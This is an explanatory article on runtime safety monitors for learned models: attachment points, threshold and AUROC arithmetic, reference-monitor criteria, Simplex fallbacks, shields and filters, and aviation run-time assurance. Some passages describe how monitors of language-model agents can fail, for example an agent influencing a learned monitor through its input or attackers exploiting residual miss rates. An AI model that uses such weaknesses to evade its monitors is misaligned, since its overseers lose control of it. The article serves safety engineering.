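# Attaching, replacing and removing runtime safety monitors around learned models

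## What a runtime safety monitor is and where it attaches

A runtime safety monitor is a component that observes a machine-learning model in use and raises an alarm or triggers an intervention when it detects signs of danger. The model might steer a drone, find a runway in a camera image, or answer questions and operate software on someone's behalf. Engineers add monitors because they cannot test such a model on every input it will meet. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, treats monitoring as an extension of testing into the period after release, when incoming data may drift from the data the model learned from.

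Runtime monitoring is older than machine learning. In conventional engineering, experts identify the hazards beforehand and write each one as a condition on measurable quantities, such as a maximum speed, which the monitor then checks. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, explain that this is hard to do for learned models because a rule about the values of a network's neurons means little to a safety engineer, and many vision tasks have no second source of information to check the network against. Many monitors for learned models therefore also learn statistical patterns from data, so they share some of the models' unreliability.

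The *protected model* is the learned model that the monitor observes. The monitor usually computes a numerical *score* and raises an *alarm* when the score reaches a *threshold*. The system then carries out an *intervention*, such as blocking an output, correcting it, rerouting the request, or handing over to a *fallback*, a simpler or more trusted component.

One component can raise the alarm and another can intervene. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023), the monitor only delivers a verdict, and a separate controller combines that verdict with the model's output to compute a "safe output". The paper's test case is weld inspection at a Renault plant, where a network judges from photographs whether a weld complies. The monitor checks the brightness and blur of each photograph, not the weld itself, and raises an alarm when these fall outside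 the range in which the network performs well.

An alarm must also come early enough to act on. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) asks designers to specify, for each monitored condition, the required response, its deadline and the authority responsible for resolving the event. The deadline matters less if the system can delay the action. *Kairos* (2026) holds an AI agent's outgoing requests at the system boundary until it sends or refuses them. The paper argues that a monitor limited to an immediate yes or no must err towards refusing legitimate work or releasing attacks.

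### One request, four attachment points

Suppose a company gives a language model access to its email and its payment system, and an employee asks it to pay the invoice that the printing firm sent this morning. A monitor can read what happens at four places, its possible *attachment points*.

A monitor at the input reads the employee's message before the model does. It should also read the invoice, because that text enters the model too. This monitor is typically an *external classifier*, a separate model that judges the text without information about how the protected model processes it.

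While the protected model processes a request, it computes a very large number of intermediate numbers, called *activations*. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on these activations, can score the request before the model generates any of its answer.

The model then drafts a reply, and a monitor at the output checks the draft before the employee sees it. This catches harm that was not evident from the request, but only after the system has done the computation to generate the draft.

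Finally the model proposes an action, such as a payment call with an amount and an account number. A monitor placed between the model and the payment system checks the call, and a simple rule may be enough, such as refusing any account that is not on the supplier list. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) attaches at this boundary, where an agent invokes its tools. Its rules can also depend on history, such as which message led to the action and which approvals came before it. The payment system's response then becomes new input to the model, and the round begins again.

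Perception systems have much the same layout. Dario and colleagues put three monitors in series around a network that detects runways during landing. One compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach cone, another checks simple image properties such as brightness and saturation, and the last reads values from the layer just before the network's output. On 2,212 synthetic test images, the detector erred on 20.2%. The last-layer monitor alone caught about a fifth of those errors and rejected 8% of the images the detector had handled correctly. All three together caught 48% of the errors and rejected 39% of the good images (these shares are calculated from the published figures, which are percentages of all images). Monitoring at more points caught more errors here, but Dario and colleagues consider the resulting loss of good images too high for safety-critical use.

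### What changes when a monitor comes or goes

Safety training adjusts a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to make harmful outputs less likely. The change is spread through the weights, so nobody can detach it afterwards. A monitor leaves the weights alone. It can observe the model's inputs, internal states and outputs, and act on the outputs, but the model computes exactly what it would without the monitor.

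This separateness is why people describe monitors as modular or "plug-in", and the description tends to run together three questions that have different answers.

Someone can add or remove a monitor without retraining the protected model if the monitor only reads from it. Dario and colleagues built their last-layer monitor without changing the detector. They ran the finished detector over its training images and recorded the range of values that accompanied correct detections. A model trained with a monitor in place is a harder case because it may have come to depend on the monitor.

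Whether a monitor needs retraining when the protected model changes depends largely on where it attaches. A check on the aircraft's position works the same way whichever detector is installed, whereas the recorded last-layer values are specific to one network. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that bases its decisions on intercepted effects, uses no internal state of the agent and assumes nothing about how the language model behaves, so its rules survive a change of model. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for clinical coordination, is more cautious about thresholds and holds that a new acting model invalidates the old baseline. The two positions are compatible because a rule can keep its meaning while the new model produces a different mix of cases, and the frequency of alarms and misses depends on that mix.

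*Is the system still safe afterwards?* Neither of the other answers settles this, so someone has to measure the whole system again. Taking all three monitors off the runway detector requires no retraining, but the share of images with an uncaught error rises from 10.5% back to 20.2%. The payment rule still works after the company installs a new language model, but if the new model tends to pay the right supplier twice, the supplier list won't catch the error.

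### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

Measuring a monitor starts with its scores. The table lists ten invented requests, five harmful and five harmless, and shows which ones set off an alarm at each of two thresholds.

| Request | Score | Truth | Alarm at 0.65 | Alarm at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | harmful | yes | yes |
| B | 0.90 | harmful | yes | yes |
| C | 0.80 | harmless | yes | yes |
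| D | 0.70 | harmful | yes | yes |
| E | 0.60 | harmful | no | yes |
| F | 0.50 | harmless | no | yes |
| G | 0.40 | harmful | no | no |
| H | 0.30 | harmless | no | no |
| I | 0.20 | harmless | no | no |
| J | 0.10 | harmless | no | no |

At a threshold of 0.65, the monitor flags one of the five harmless requests, C, which gives a *false-positive rate* of 20%. It misses two of the five harmful ones, E and G, which gives a *miss rate* of 40%. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 catches E and cuts the miss rate to 20%, but it also flags F and raises the false-positive rate to 40%. No threshold brings both rates to zero, because the harmless request C scores higher than three of the harmful ones.

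The two rates at the deployed threshold make up the monitor's *operating point*. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the term the same way, except that it counts harmful cases caught rather than missed, which gives the same information. It distinguishes the operating point from probability calibration, which concerns whether, for example, 80% of the cases with a score of 0.8 are harmful.

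Researchers often report the *AUROC* instead, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. The table has 25 such pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.84. It is the same at either threshold because the calculation doesn't use one.

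Halving every score in the table leaves their order and the AUROC unchanged but lowers the highest score to 0.475. A monitor with its threshold still at 0.65 would then raise no alarms and miss every harmful request. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), on object detection with laser sensors, distinguishes this kind of shift from a loss of separation between good and bad cases. Changing the threshold compensates for the shift but cannot restore lost separation.

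In practice, a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at its operating threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) evaluates monitors for language-model agents, and one that combines activations with externally observable signals reaches an AUROC of 0.957 on one dataset. At a threshold certified to keep false positives within 5%, it catches 64% of the cases it should catch. A threshold may also produce a different false-positive rate from the one intended. On another dataset, an uncertified threshold meant to give 10% false positives gave 11.4%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) measures ranking separately from coverage at the chosen operating point, and compares the intended false-positive rate with the rate a threshold actually produces on other harmless data.

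When harmful requests are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. If a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 20% will raise 80 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) warns that averages such as AUROC often hide how a detector behaves at very low false-positive rates.

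Someone still has to choose the threshold. Live traffic alone is a poor guide because the correct answers are often unavailable at run time, as Naveed and colleagues note. The procedure in *ClinGuard* begins in shadow mode, in which the system records every verdict but acts on none. Clinicians who did not write the care pathway then review a sample that includes extra cases from near the threshold, and the pathway's owner weighs the burden of alerts against the misses. *ClinGuard* suggests a working minimum of a few hundred transactions per pathway and unit, but does not claim to have validated that number.

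The reviewers' definition of a harmful case matters as much as the number of cases they review. LNE, a French testing and certification body, tested the weld-inspection monitor on 11,000 images. Depending on the type of defect, the monitor found between 90% and 100% of the badly degraded photographs, and roughly a fifth to a third of its alarms were false. The detection rate for degraded photographs is good, but the test did not measure how often the monitor misses a wrong verdict on a weld.

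### What security engineers require

Computer security researchers have studied whether a check can be relied on at all, a separate question from its error rate, since *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). In that report, a panel advised the US Air Force on computers shared by users with different security clearances. The panel assumed a malicious user with legitimate access to the machine and proposed the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do.

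Anderson's panel set three requirements for the mechanism that does this. It must be tamper-proof, or its verdicts can't be trusted. The system must always invoke it, because any program that can run without the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough that people can analyze and test it and be sure they have done so completely, because otherwise nobody knows whether it works in all cases.

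The panel applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with this check suspended, so it was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the reference monitor, the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The requirements are still current. CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces a control from the US standards institute NIST that repeats them nearly word for word, and NIST's glossary entry *general reference monitor concept* widens the idea to any mechanism that enforces a constraint.

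Whether the system always invokes the monitor depends on how the system is wired and has little to do with whether the monitor is learned. A gateway can call a classifier as dependably as it calls a rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) allows the monitor to consist of several enforcement points, provided that together they cover every security-relevant action before it runs and that nothing can bypass them. The monitor's own logic cannot guarantee either condition. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists complete coverage and the exclusion of alternative paths among its deployment assumptions, which the people who build the system have to make true. Nothing outside a language model enforces rules written into its prompt, and Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, find that such rules satisfy none of Anderson's criteria.

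An operator can protect a monitor's weights from tampering by restricting access to them, as with any other file. But if the monitor is itself a language model, it also reads text, and Li and colleagues observe that some of this text comes from the agent it is supposed to check. Whether influence through the input counts as tampering depends partly on the definition, since the weights stay intact. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) cautiously leaves learned classifiers out of the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the system to be secure.

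Verification is the hardest requirement for a learned monitor to meet. A tester can check that a payment rule refuses every account missing from the list, but "harmful request" has no complete definition to test against. Small monitors are also hard to verify. A probe may have only a few thousand weights, but its score also depends on the much larger network that supplies the activations. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of a probabilistic reference monitor that might correctly refuse unauthorised access 99% of the time, while an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. A miss rate measured on a random sample is limited evidence of how well a monitor will handle inputs chosen by an attacker.

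The usual compromise is to have a learned classifier give a verdict and deterministic code enforce it. The guarantees then cover only the enforcement. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* proves that the actions its monitor allows satisfy the contract whatever the model proposes, assuming that the monitor sees every effect and that the system extracts events correctly. If a rule depends on whether a message contains confidential data, and a classifier decides that, such a proof can show that the monitor follows the classifier's verdict but not that the verdict is correct.

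Turning each verdict into a yes or no loses further information. Suppose a rule forbids sending a file if either of two earlier messages was confidential, and a classifier gives each message a 0.4 probability of being confidential. With a threshold of 0.5, both messages pass and the file is sent. If the two are independent, though, the probability that at least one was confidential is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.64. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) therefore carries the probabilities through the whole rule and applies one threshold at the end, which here blocks the file. If the classifier gives 0.1 when it should have given 0.9, that error carries through to the final probability.

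## Monitors that override actions and hand over to a safe fallback

There is no complete definition of a harmful request, but engineers who control machines can often define dangerous states exactly, such as a car having hit a wall, and predict how the machine moves from one state to the next. A monitor then only has to check that a simpler controller could still keep the machine out of danger after the learned model's action, without judging whether the action is a good one.

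### The Simplex architecture

The best-known arrangement of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the term to 1998 work by Seto and others, and its use in aerospace to Lui Sha, who in 2001 described the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it more broadly as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

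In each control cycle, an unverified controller, here the protected model, proposes an action. A verified fallback has its own action available, which may be slow or crude. The monitor selects which action to send to the machine.

The decision to hand over depends on two sets of states that *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines. A state is *admissible* if it satisfies all the safety constraints and operating limits. An admissible state is *recoverable* if the fallback can take over there and keep every later state recoverable. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because no brakes could stop the car in time.

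At each check, the monitor reads the current state and computes which states the proposed action could lead to before the next check. If all those states are recoverable, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately, while the machine is still in a recoverable state, because the fallback can't keep the machine safe once it has left the recoverable set.

Most of the engineering effort goes into describing the recoverable set. For some fallbacks it is a simple shape, such as the ellipsoid in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), which contains the states x for which xᵀPx < 1. The matrix P depends on the fallback's design, and checking whether a state lies inside the ellipsoid takes a few multiplications. Traffic has no such fixed shape because the obstacles move. The vehicle monitor in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) therefore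 computes the region that the vehicle could reach within a short time as the vehicle drives. It switches to a collision-avoiding controller if that region touches an obstacle or the region that another vehicle could reach. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives the computing time this takes as a reason to prefer Simplex on machines with limited resources, because engineers can work out much of Simplex's switching condition in advance.

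### A car that must stop in time

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback brakes at 8 m/s² until the car stops, which takes 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m. The learned controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and the monitor runs every 0.1 s.

Switching at 25 m would be too late. Suppose the gap is 25.5 m, so the monitor lets the learned controller continue, and the controller accelerates as hard as it can. In 0.1 s the car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 m and reaches 20.3 m/s. From that speed it needs 20.3²/16 ≈ 25.76 m to stop, but it has only 23.49 m left. It hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s, even though the fallback brakes fully from the next check.

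The monitor therefore has to leave room for the worst possible cycle and for the braking that follows it, which comes to 2.015 + 25.76, or about 27.8 m. Below that gap the fallback must take over. For a speed v, a cycle length T, a maximum acceleration a and a braking rate b, the same calculation gives

minimum gap = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b).

At 10 m/s the car needs only about 7.6 m to stop. Because of the extra margin, the monitor will sometimes brake when the learned controller was about to brake anyway. The monitor uses the same margin for every controller, because any of them might accelerate as hard as the engine allows instead of braking.

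### Why the learned controller can be replaced

The proof that this car never hits the obstacle proceeds one cycle at a time. It assumes that the gap is at least the car's braking distance at the start of a cycle. If the monitor lets the learned controller act, the threshold ensures that the gap still covers the braking distance at the end of the cycle, even under full acceleration, and anything gentler leaves more room. If the fallback brakes instead, the gap and the braking distance shrink by the same amount. In both cases the assumption holds at the start of the next cycle, so it holds for the whole drive if it held at the beginning.

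The proof's only assumption about the learned controller is that it cannot accelerate the vehicle at more than 3 m/s², which is a limit of the engine. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the network without changing the proof. However, the guarantee covers only collisions. A new network that tends to drive close to obstacles will trigger the fallback more often, which passengers will notice.

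The other numbers describe the car, its sensors and its timing, and the proof fails if they are wrong. The table shows how much the required gap changes when only one condition changes.

| Condition | Gap at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 27.8 m |
| Engine can accelerate at 5 m/s² | 28.3 m |
| Distance sensor may read 1 m too long | 28.8 m |
| Brakes respond 0.2 s late, at constant speed meanwhile | 31.8 m |
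| Wet road limits braking to 6 m/s² | 36.4 m |

The road surface matters far more than the engine. If the monitor still switches at 27.8 m on the wet road, the car can hit the obstacle at about 10 m/s, and checking the monitor's code would not reveal the problem. The example also assumes that the obstacle is stationary.

Overriding the learned controller helps only if the fallback works. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the unverified controller. If the learned controller and the fallback run on the same computer and it hangs, neither can control the system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey, describes two schools of thought about how much engineers must prove beforehand. One requires extensive verification of the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic, while the other does not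 assume that the fallback is safe.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, describe a system that checks the fallback's commands at run time. Nobody has to prove the fallback safe in advance, so even a neural network can serve as one. Designs of this kind check a whole sequence of commands before using it and keep an earlier, approved sequence in case the check doesn't finish in time. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks steer groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally issue unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions. The proof relies on the run-time check instead of the fallback, and the check still needs an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

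In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained controllers that choose both a command and how long to hold it. Their monitor uses a simplified, linear model to predict a safety-critical quantity, such as a tilt angle, one step ahead. If the prediction exceeds a limit, a conventional controller takes over and updates its command at the shortest interval. The limit is set below the angle at which this fallback would no longer have enough control power to correct the machine. Such a linear model may be accurate for one machine but not for another.

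Haroon and colleagues then tested numerically whether each step of the fallback leaves the modelled machine at least as close to balance as before. This held for an inverted pendulum, a pole on a cart and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. It did not hold for a full three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables, which they deliberately kept in the study. In the main result for that craft, the learned controller flew without a single intervention. That is good evidence about the learned controller, but we cannot tell from it whether the fallback would have saved the craft.

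### Shields and smallest corrections

Simplex temporarily takes control away from the learned model. A monitor can instead leave the model in control and change only the actions that would be unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls such a monitor a *shield*. It presents shields for reinforcement learning, in which a model, called the agent, learns by trial and error from rewards.

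A shield can act before the agent's decision, by giving it a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the decision, by replacing the chosen action if it is unsafe. The second approach suits a model that has already been trained, because the agent needs no information about the shield. If the agent can rank several actions, the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one; otherwise it substitutes a safe action that its designers chose beforehand. However, in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents trained with a shield performed better than agents that received one only after training.

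Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and flows out at up to 1 litre per second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

To build the shield, the designer writes these facts down as a coarse model of the tank and treats control as a game. The environment chooses any flow the model allows, and the controller chooses the valve position. The game has 602 states, and an algorithm finds every one from which the controller can keep to the rules forever, whatever the environment does. These winning states correspond to the recoverable set in Simplex, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to lead to another winning state. It does not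 allow the controller to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow add 6 litres, enough to fill the tank from 94 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes no more than it must. Any action it forbids could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. Both proofs assume that the model is accurate. If the inflow can actually reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres may add 9 and flood the floor, even though the shield works exactly as proved.

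This shield chooses from a short list of actions, but acceleration and steering vary continuously. For these a *safety filter* can look for the permitted command closest to the proposed one. It uses a *barrier function* h, which assigns each state a number that is zero or more if the state is safe in the sense needed here, that is, recoverable. For the car, h can be the gap minus the braking distance. The filter allows a command only if

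h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(state),

where γ is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1. In each cycle, then, the margin may shrink by no more than the fraction γ. After k cycles it is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its original value, which can approach zero but never fall below it.

If the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 35 m, its braking distance is 25 m, so the margin h is 10 m. With γ = 0.2, h must be at least 8 m after the next cycle. Holding the speed uses 2 m of the gap and leaves h at exactly 8 m, whereas accelerating at 3 m/s² would leave it at about 7.2 m. If the learned controller outputs that acceleration, the filter reduces it to zero and changes nothing else. The car can always satisfy the condition, because full braking keeps h constant.

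With γ = 1, the condition only requires the next state to be recoverable, so the filter leaves the learned controller alone until the gap falls below 27.8 m. Simplex would then brake fully, but the filter makes only the correction needed. If the car is still travelling at 20 m/s when the gap reaches 27 m, the filter only prevents acceleration. At 26 m it brakes at about 4 m/s², and at 25 m it brakes at the full 8 m/s². A smaller γ makes the correction start earlier and more gently. The filter depends on the same assumptions about sensors, brakes and timing as the Simplex switch. It also needs a suitable h, which is hard to find for complicated machines, so some researchers train a neural network to supply one.

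Both designs can suffer from *chattering*, which means rapidly alternating between taking control and returning it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists it as a drawback of filters, but a carelessly designed Simplex switch produces it too. If the monitor takes over at a gap of 27.7 m, one cycle of braking brings the car to 19.2 m/s with a gap of 25.74 m. The threshold at that speed is 25.70 m, so the monitor returns control immediately. If the learned controller then accelerated, the brakes would come on again a tenth of a second later. The ride would be safe but very unpleasant. A simple remedy is to make the gap required for returning control a few metres larger than the gap at which the monitor takes over.

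### Which rules a monitor can enforce

All the rules so far say that something bad must never happen. Alshiekh and colleagues formally define such a rule, called a *safety property*, as one where every history that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Examples are "the water level never falls below 1 litre" and "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". A monitor can detect the moment either rule is broken, and with a good enough model it can act before that moment.

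No finite history can break the rule "the robot eventually delivers the parcel", because however long the robot has taken, it might still deliver the parcel later. A monitor therefore never has a reason to step in. If the rule is "the robot delivers the parcel within an hour", it fails at a definite moment, which a monitor can detect. To enforce the deadline, though, the monitor must intervene while there is still time, and it needs a fallback that can deliver the parcel, since braking would only stop the robot.

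A fallback that stops the machine is easy to overrate because it satisfies many safety properties perfectly. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a shield that screened every action of a simulated robot arm against four conditions. The shield removed 98 to 100% of the violations on five single-arm tasks and 34.9% on a sixth task, but the robot completed none of the six. The researchers had placed a forbidden zone across the middle of the workspace, and the condition that guarded it discarded the robot's entire action on 75 to 100% of steps.

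The test for the shield counted violations but not completed tasks, so a shield that stopped the robot got a near-perfect score. A filter that selected the nearest permitted movement would have interfered less than one that discarded the whole action, but no enforcement method can correct a misplaced forbidden zone. Tests of a safety rule also need to measure useful work, just as a miss rate needs to be reported with a false-positive rate.

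### Written rules for language-model agents

The same method applies to software agents that act through tools, as with the history-dependent rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. For the company that lets a language model pay its invoices, such a rule might allow a payment only if the account is on the supplier list, a manager has approved the invoice, and the invoice has not already been paid. The last condition blocks duplicate payments, which the supplier list alone would not stop.

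All three conditions are safety properties, because the monitor can check each one from the history up to the proposed payment. A requirement to pay every invoice eventually is not a safety property. Adding a 30-day deadline makes it one, but a monitor that can only refuse payments cannot enforce the deadline. It could alert a clerk on day 25, and the clerk would then be the fallback.

Prediction matters less for an agent making a payment than for a car, because the monitor checks the payment before it happens, and refusing it usually leaves everything as it was. The exceptions are tasks that are dangerous to leave half done. For example, an agent might cancel a flight to book a better one, only for the monitor to refuse the new booking because it exceeds the budget. Both decisions follow the rules, but the traveller has no flight. The Simplex idea of a recoverable state would help here,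 since the monitor could check the new booking before allowing the cancellation.

The assumptions also change. The monitor no longer relies on assumptions about physics, but it still needs a form of sensing, because it must see every action and interpret it correctly. A rule about repeat payments works only if the system recognises when two differently worded calls concern the same invoice. It can simply compare invoice numbers if they are reliable, but otherwise it may need a learned classifier.

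### Aviation guidance on run-time assurance

Aviation calls this family of methods *run-time assurance* and has a standard for it. Conventional certification requires evidence from each component's development that the component does what its requirements say and nothing else. Developers can't supply this evidence in the usual form for a neural network because nothing in its source code can be traced back to the intent of the design (Cofer, 2020, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*). Under *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, an unproven component such as a neural network can fly as long as proven components monitor it and take over when necessary. ASTM lists this edition as active and wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind, though it may also apply to aspects of manned aviation.

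The standard separates the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the fallback takes over. In the braking example, the limit is a gap of zero, and the threshold is a gap of 27.8 m at a speed of 20 m/s. If the aircraft crosses the limit, the whole assurance system has failed, regardless of what the unproven component did.

ASTM also requires designers to identify the operating conditions in which some monitor can reliably detect trouble, and those in which some fallback can reliably deal with it. The aircraft may rely on the system only where both conditions hold. For example, a monitor that detects engine trouble at any altitude is of little use when the aircraft is too low for the fallback to recover it.

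Other requirements closely match the assumptions in the car's proof. Designers must quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, ensure switching causes no dangerous jolt, and detect failures in the monitor, the switch and the fallback themselves. An *input manager* checks sensor data before these components use it. ASTM recommends agreeing on a limit for false alarms and taking measures against chattering. It also advises designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for designing the unproven component well.

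The standard's example of an unproven component is a human pilot. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s lets the pilot fly until impact with the ground is imminent. It then performs a recovery manoeuvre, which the 2021 survey describes as a predefined roll and pull, and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. A pilot's licence doesn't prove that the pilot will never become disoriented or lose consciousness. The system works regardless of why the pilot failed to pull up, and it could override a neural network in the same way.

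When the burden of proof moves from an unproven component to the monitor and the fallback, they need the same level of assurance that the component's job would have required, according to Nagarajan and colleagues, who describe the drafting of the 2021 edition. If a failure in that job could be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the fallback must all meet the most demanding level. The approach is worthwhile when they are much simpler than the network.

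The 2021 edition also lets developers upgrade the unproven component after the first certification, with the aim of minimizing later changes to the approval. This permission is the practical counterpart of the proof in which the learned controller appears only through the engine's limits. It has the same limits as the proof, so an upgraded network is not protected if it takes the aircraft into conditions beyond the computed coverage.

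An industry standard is not a regulator's approval, and ASTM noted that no accepted formal guidance then existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such components. How to certify them is still an open question. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing certification standards may not be adequate for machine learning. The study, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored but has not adopted as policy, instead builds a structured safety argument that covers the network itself, including its training data and robustness. The FAA and NASA are considering the framework behind that argument as an alternative way to show compliance.

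### A test on a taxiing aircraft

Cofer, of the aerospace company Collins, based a demonstration on the first edition (2017) of the ASTM standard. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far an aircraft was from the centre line of the runway or taxiway, and the steering followed that estimate. The monitoring system had to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it more often than necessary, because an aircraft stopped on a runway is also a hazard. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the team built the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, with partial support from the US defence research agency DARPA.

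Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line without using the neural network. The preferred one used satellite positioning. The second used conventional vision software to detect the line in the camera image, and took over when the satellite signal was missing or less accurate. The third used measured accelerations and was the reserve when neither of the others was available. A selector continually chose the estimate with the highest confidence. A separate monitor checked whether the network's current input resembled its training data, and the system used the result to decide when it could lift a temporary restriction.

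A *contingency manager* then told the aircraft to carry on, slow down or halt. It considered both the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked, a prediction the braking example also needs. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover and the monitors time to produce more certain results, so the aircraft did not have to halt every time there was doubt. The team automatically generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that both met those specifications.

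The team deliberately trained the network badly to produce dangerous behaviour. They trained one version only on morning images and then had it steer at four in the afternoon. Cofer shows this version first without the monitoring system and then with it. They trained another version only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. Cofer reports that the monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both monitored cases.

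The test shows that the whole chain works against a realistic fault, from the position estimate to the command that stops the aircraft. None of the three position monitors had to identify the fault. The team picked the fault themselves, and Cofer does not report the number of runs, the miss rate or the number of unnecessary stops, so the test does not establish how often the chain works. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) likewise presents the work as a demonstration of how several technologies could ensure safe operation.

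Cofer also notes that, for the method in general, engineers may not always be able to find monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because satellites and accelerometers supply the second source of information that many vision tasks lack, and an aircraft on the ground can nearly always stop.

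## Monitors that judge when a perception model is unreliable

The taxiing aircraft could check its network against a satellite position, but most camera tasks offer no such comparison. A rule that checked whether a network had missed a pedestrian would itself have to recognise pedestrians, and engineers use a network because nobody knows how to write that rule. Developers can count the network's errors during testing because people have labelled the test images, but the images that arrive while the car is driving have no labels.

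*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of emergency braking. A simple rule could stop the car whenever a laser measures that an object is too close, but the car would then stop far too often. The laser can't distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow down a little. The camera image contains the missing information, but a rule about raw pixel values can't extract it.

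A monitor can partially check a perception model's output. It can flag an object that keeps appearing and disappearing between video frames, or compare a network's estimate of an object's position with data from a second camera or a laser. Ferreira and colleagues note that checks against other sensors work mainly for tasks with a geometrical component. A laser can't be used to check whether a speed sign reads 30 or 80, for example.

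Most perception monitors rely on a quantity that the system can compute without knowing the right answer and that tends to change when the model performs badly. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, calls this quantity a surrogate. Developers usually have to learn from data which values indicate that the model may be unreliable.

### Four kinds of monitor

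| Kind | What it reads | What it outputs | Does it need the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-condition check | Other sensors, or simple properties of the input | Inside or outside the intended conditions | No |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | The input, or the activations it produces | A score for how much the input differs from the training data | Only if it uses activations |
| Activation-pattern check | Activations | Whether they resemble those recorded for correct answers | Yes |
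| Error predictor | Usually activations, sometimes the input or output | A score for how likely the model is to be wrong | Usually |

Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its *operational design domain*. For the runway detector of Dario and colleagues, these include a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, a roll angle of at most 10° either way, and clear daylight without fog. People can read and verify such rules, but a monitor can only check conditions it can measure. The dataset contained no weather records, so the detector's monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude.

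Developers can sometimes estimate how much a rule of this kind contributes. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a component meant for use in Germany. If half of all uses outside the intended conditions happen abroad, and a location check detects 99% of those, the check alone catches 49.5% of all uses outside the intended conditions. When developers can't write the conditions as rules, they can train a monitor instead. Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, train one that predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its domain.

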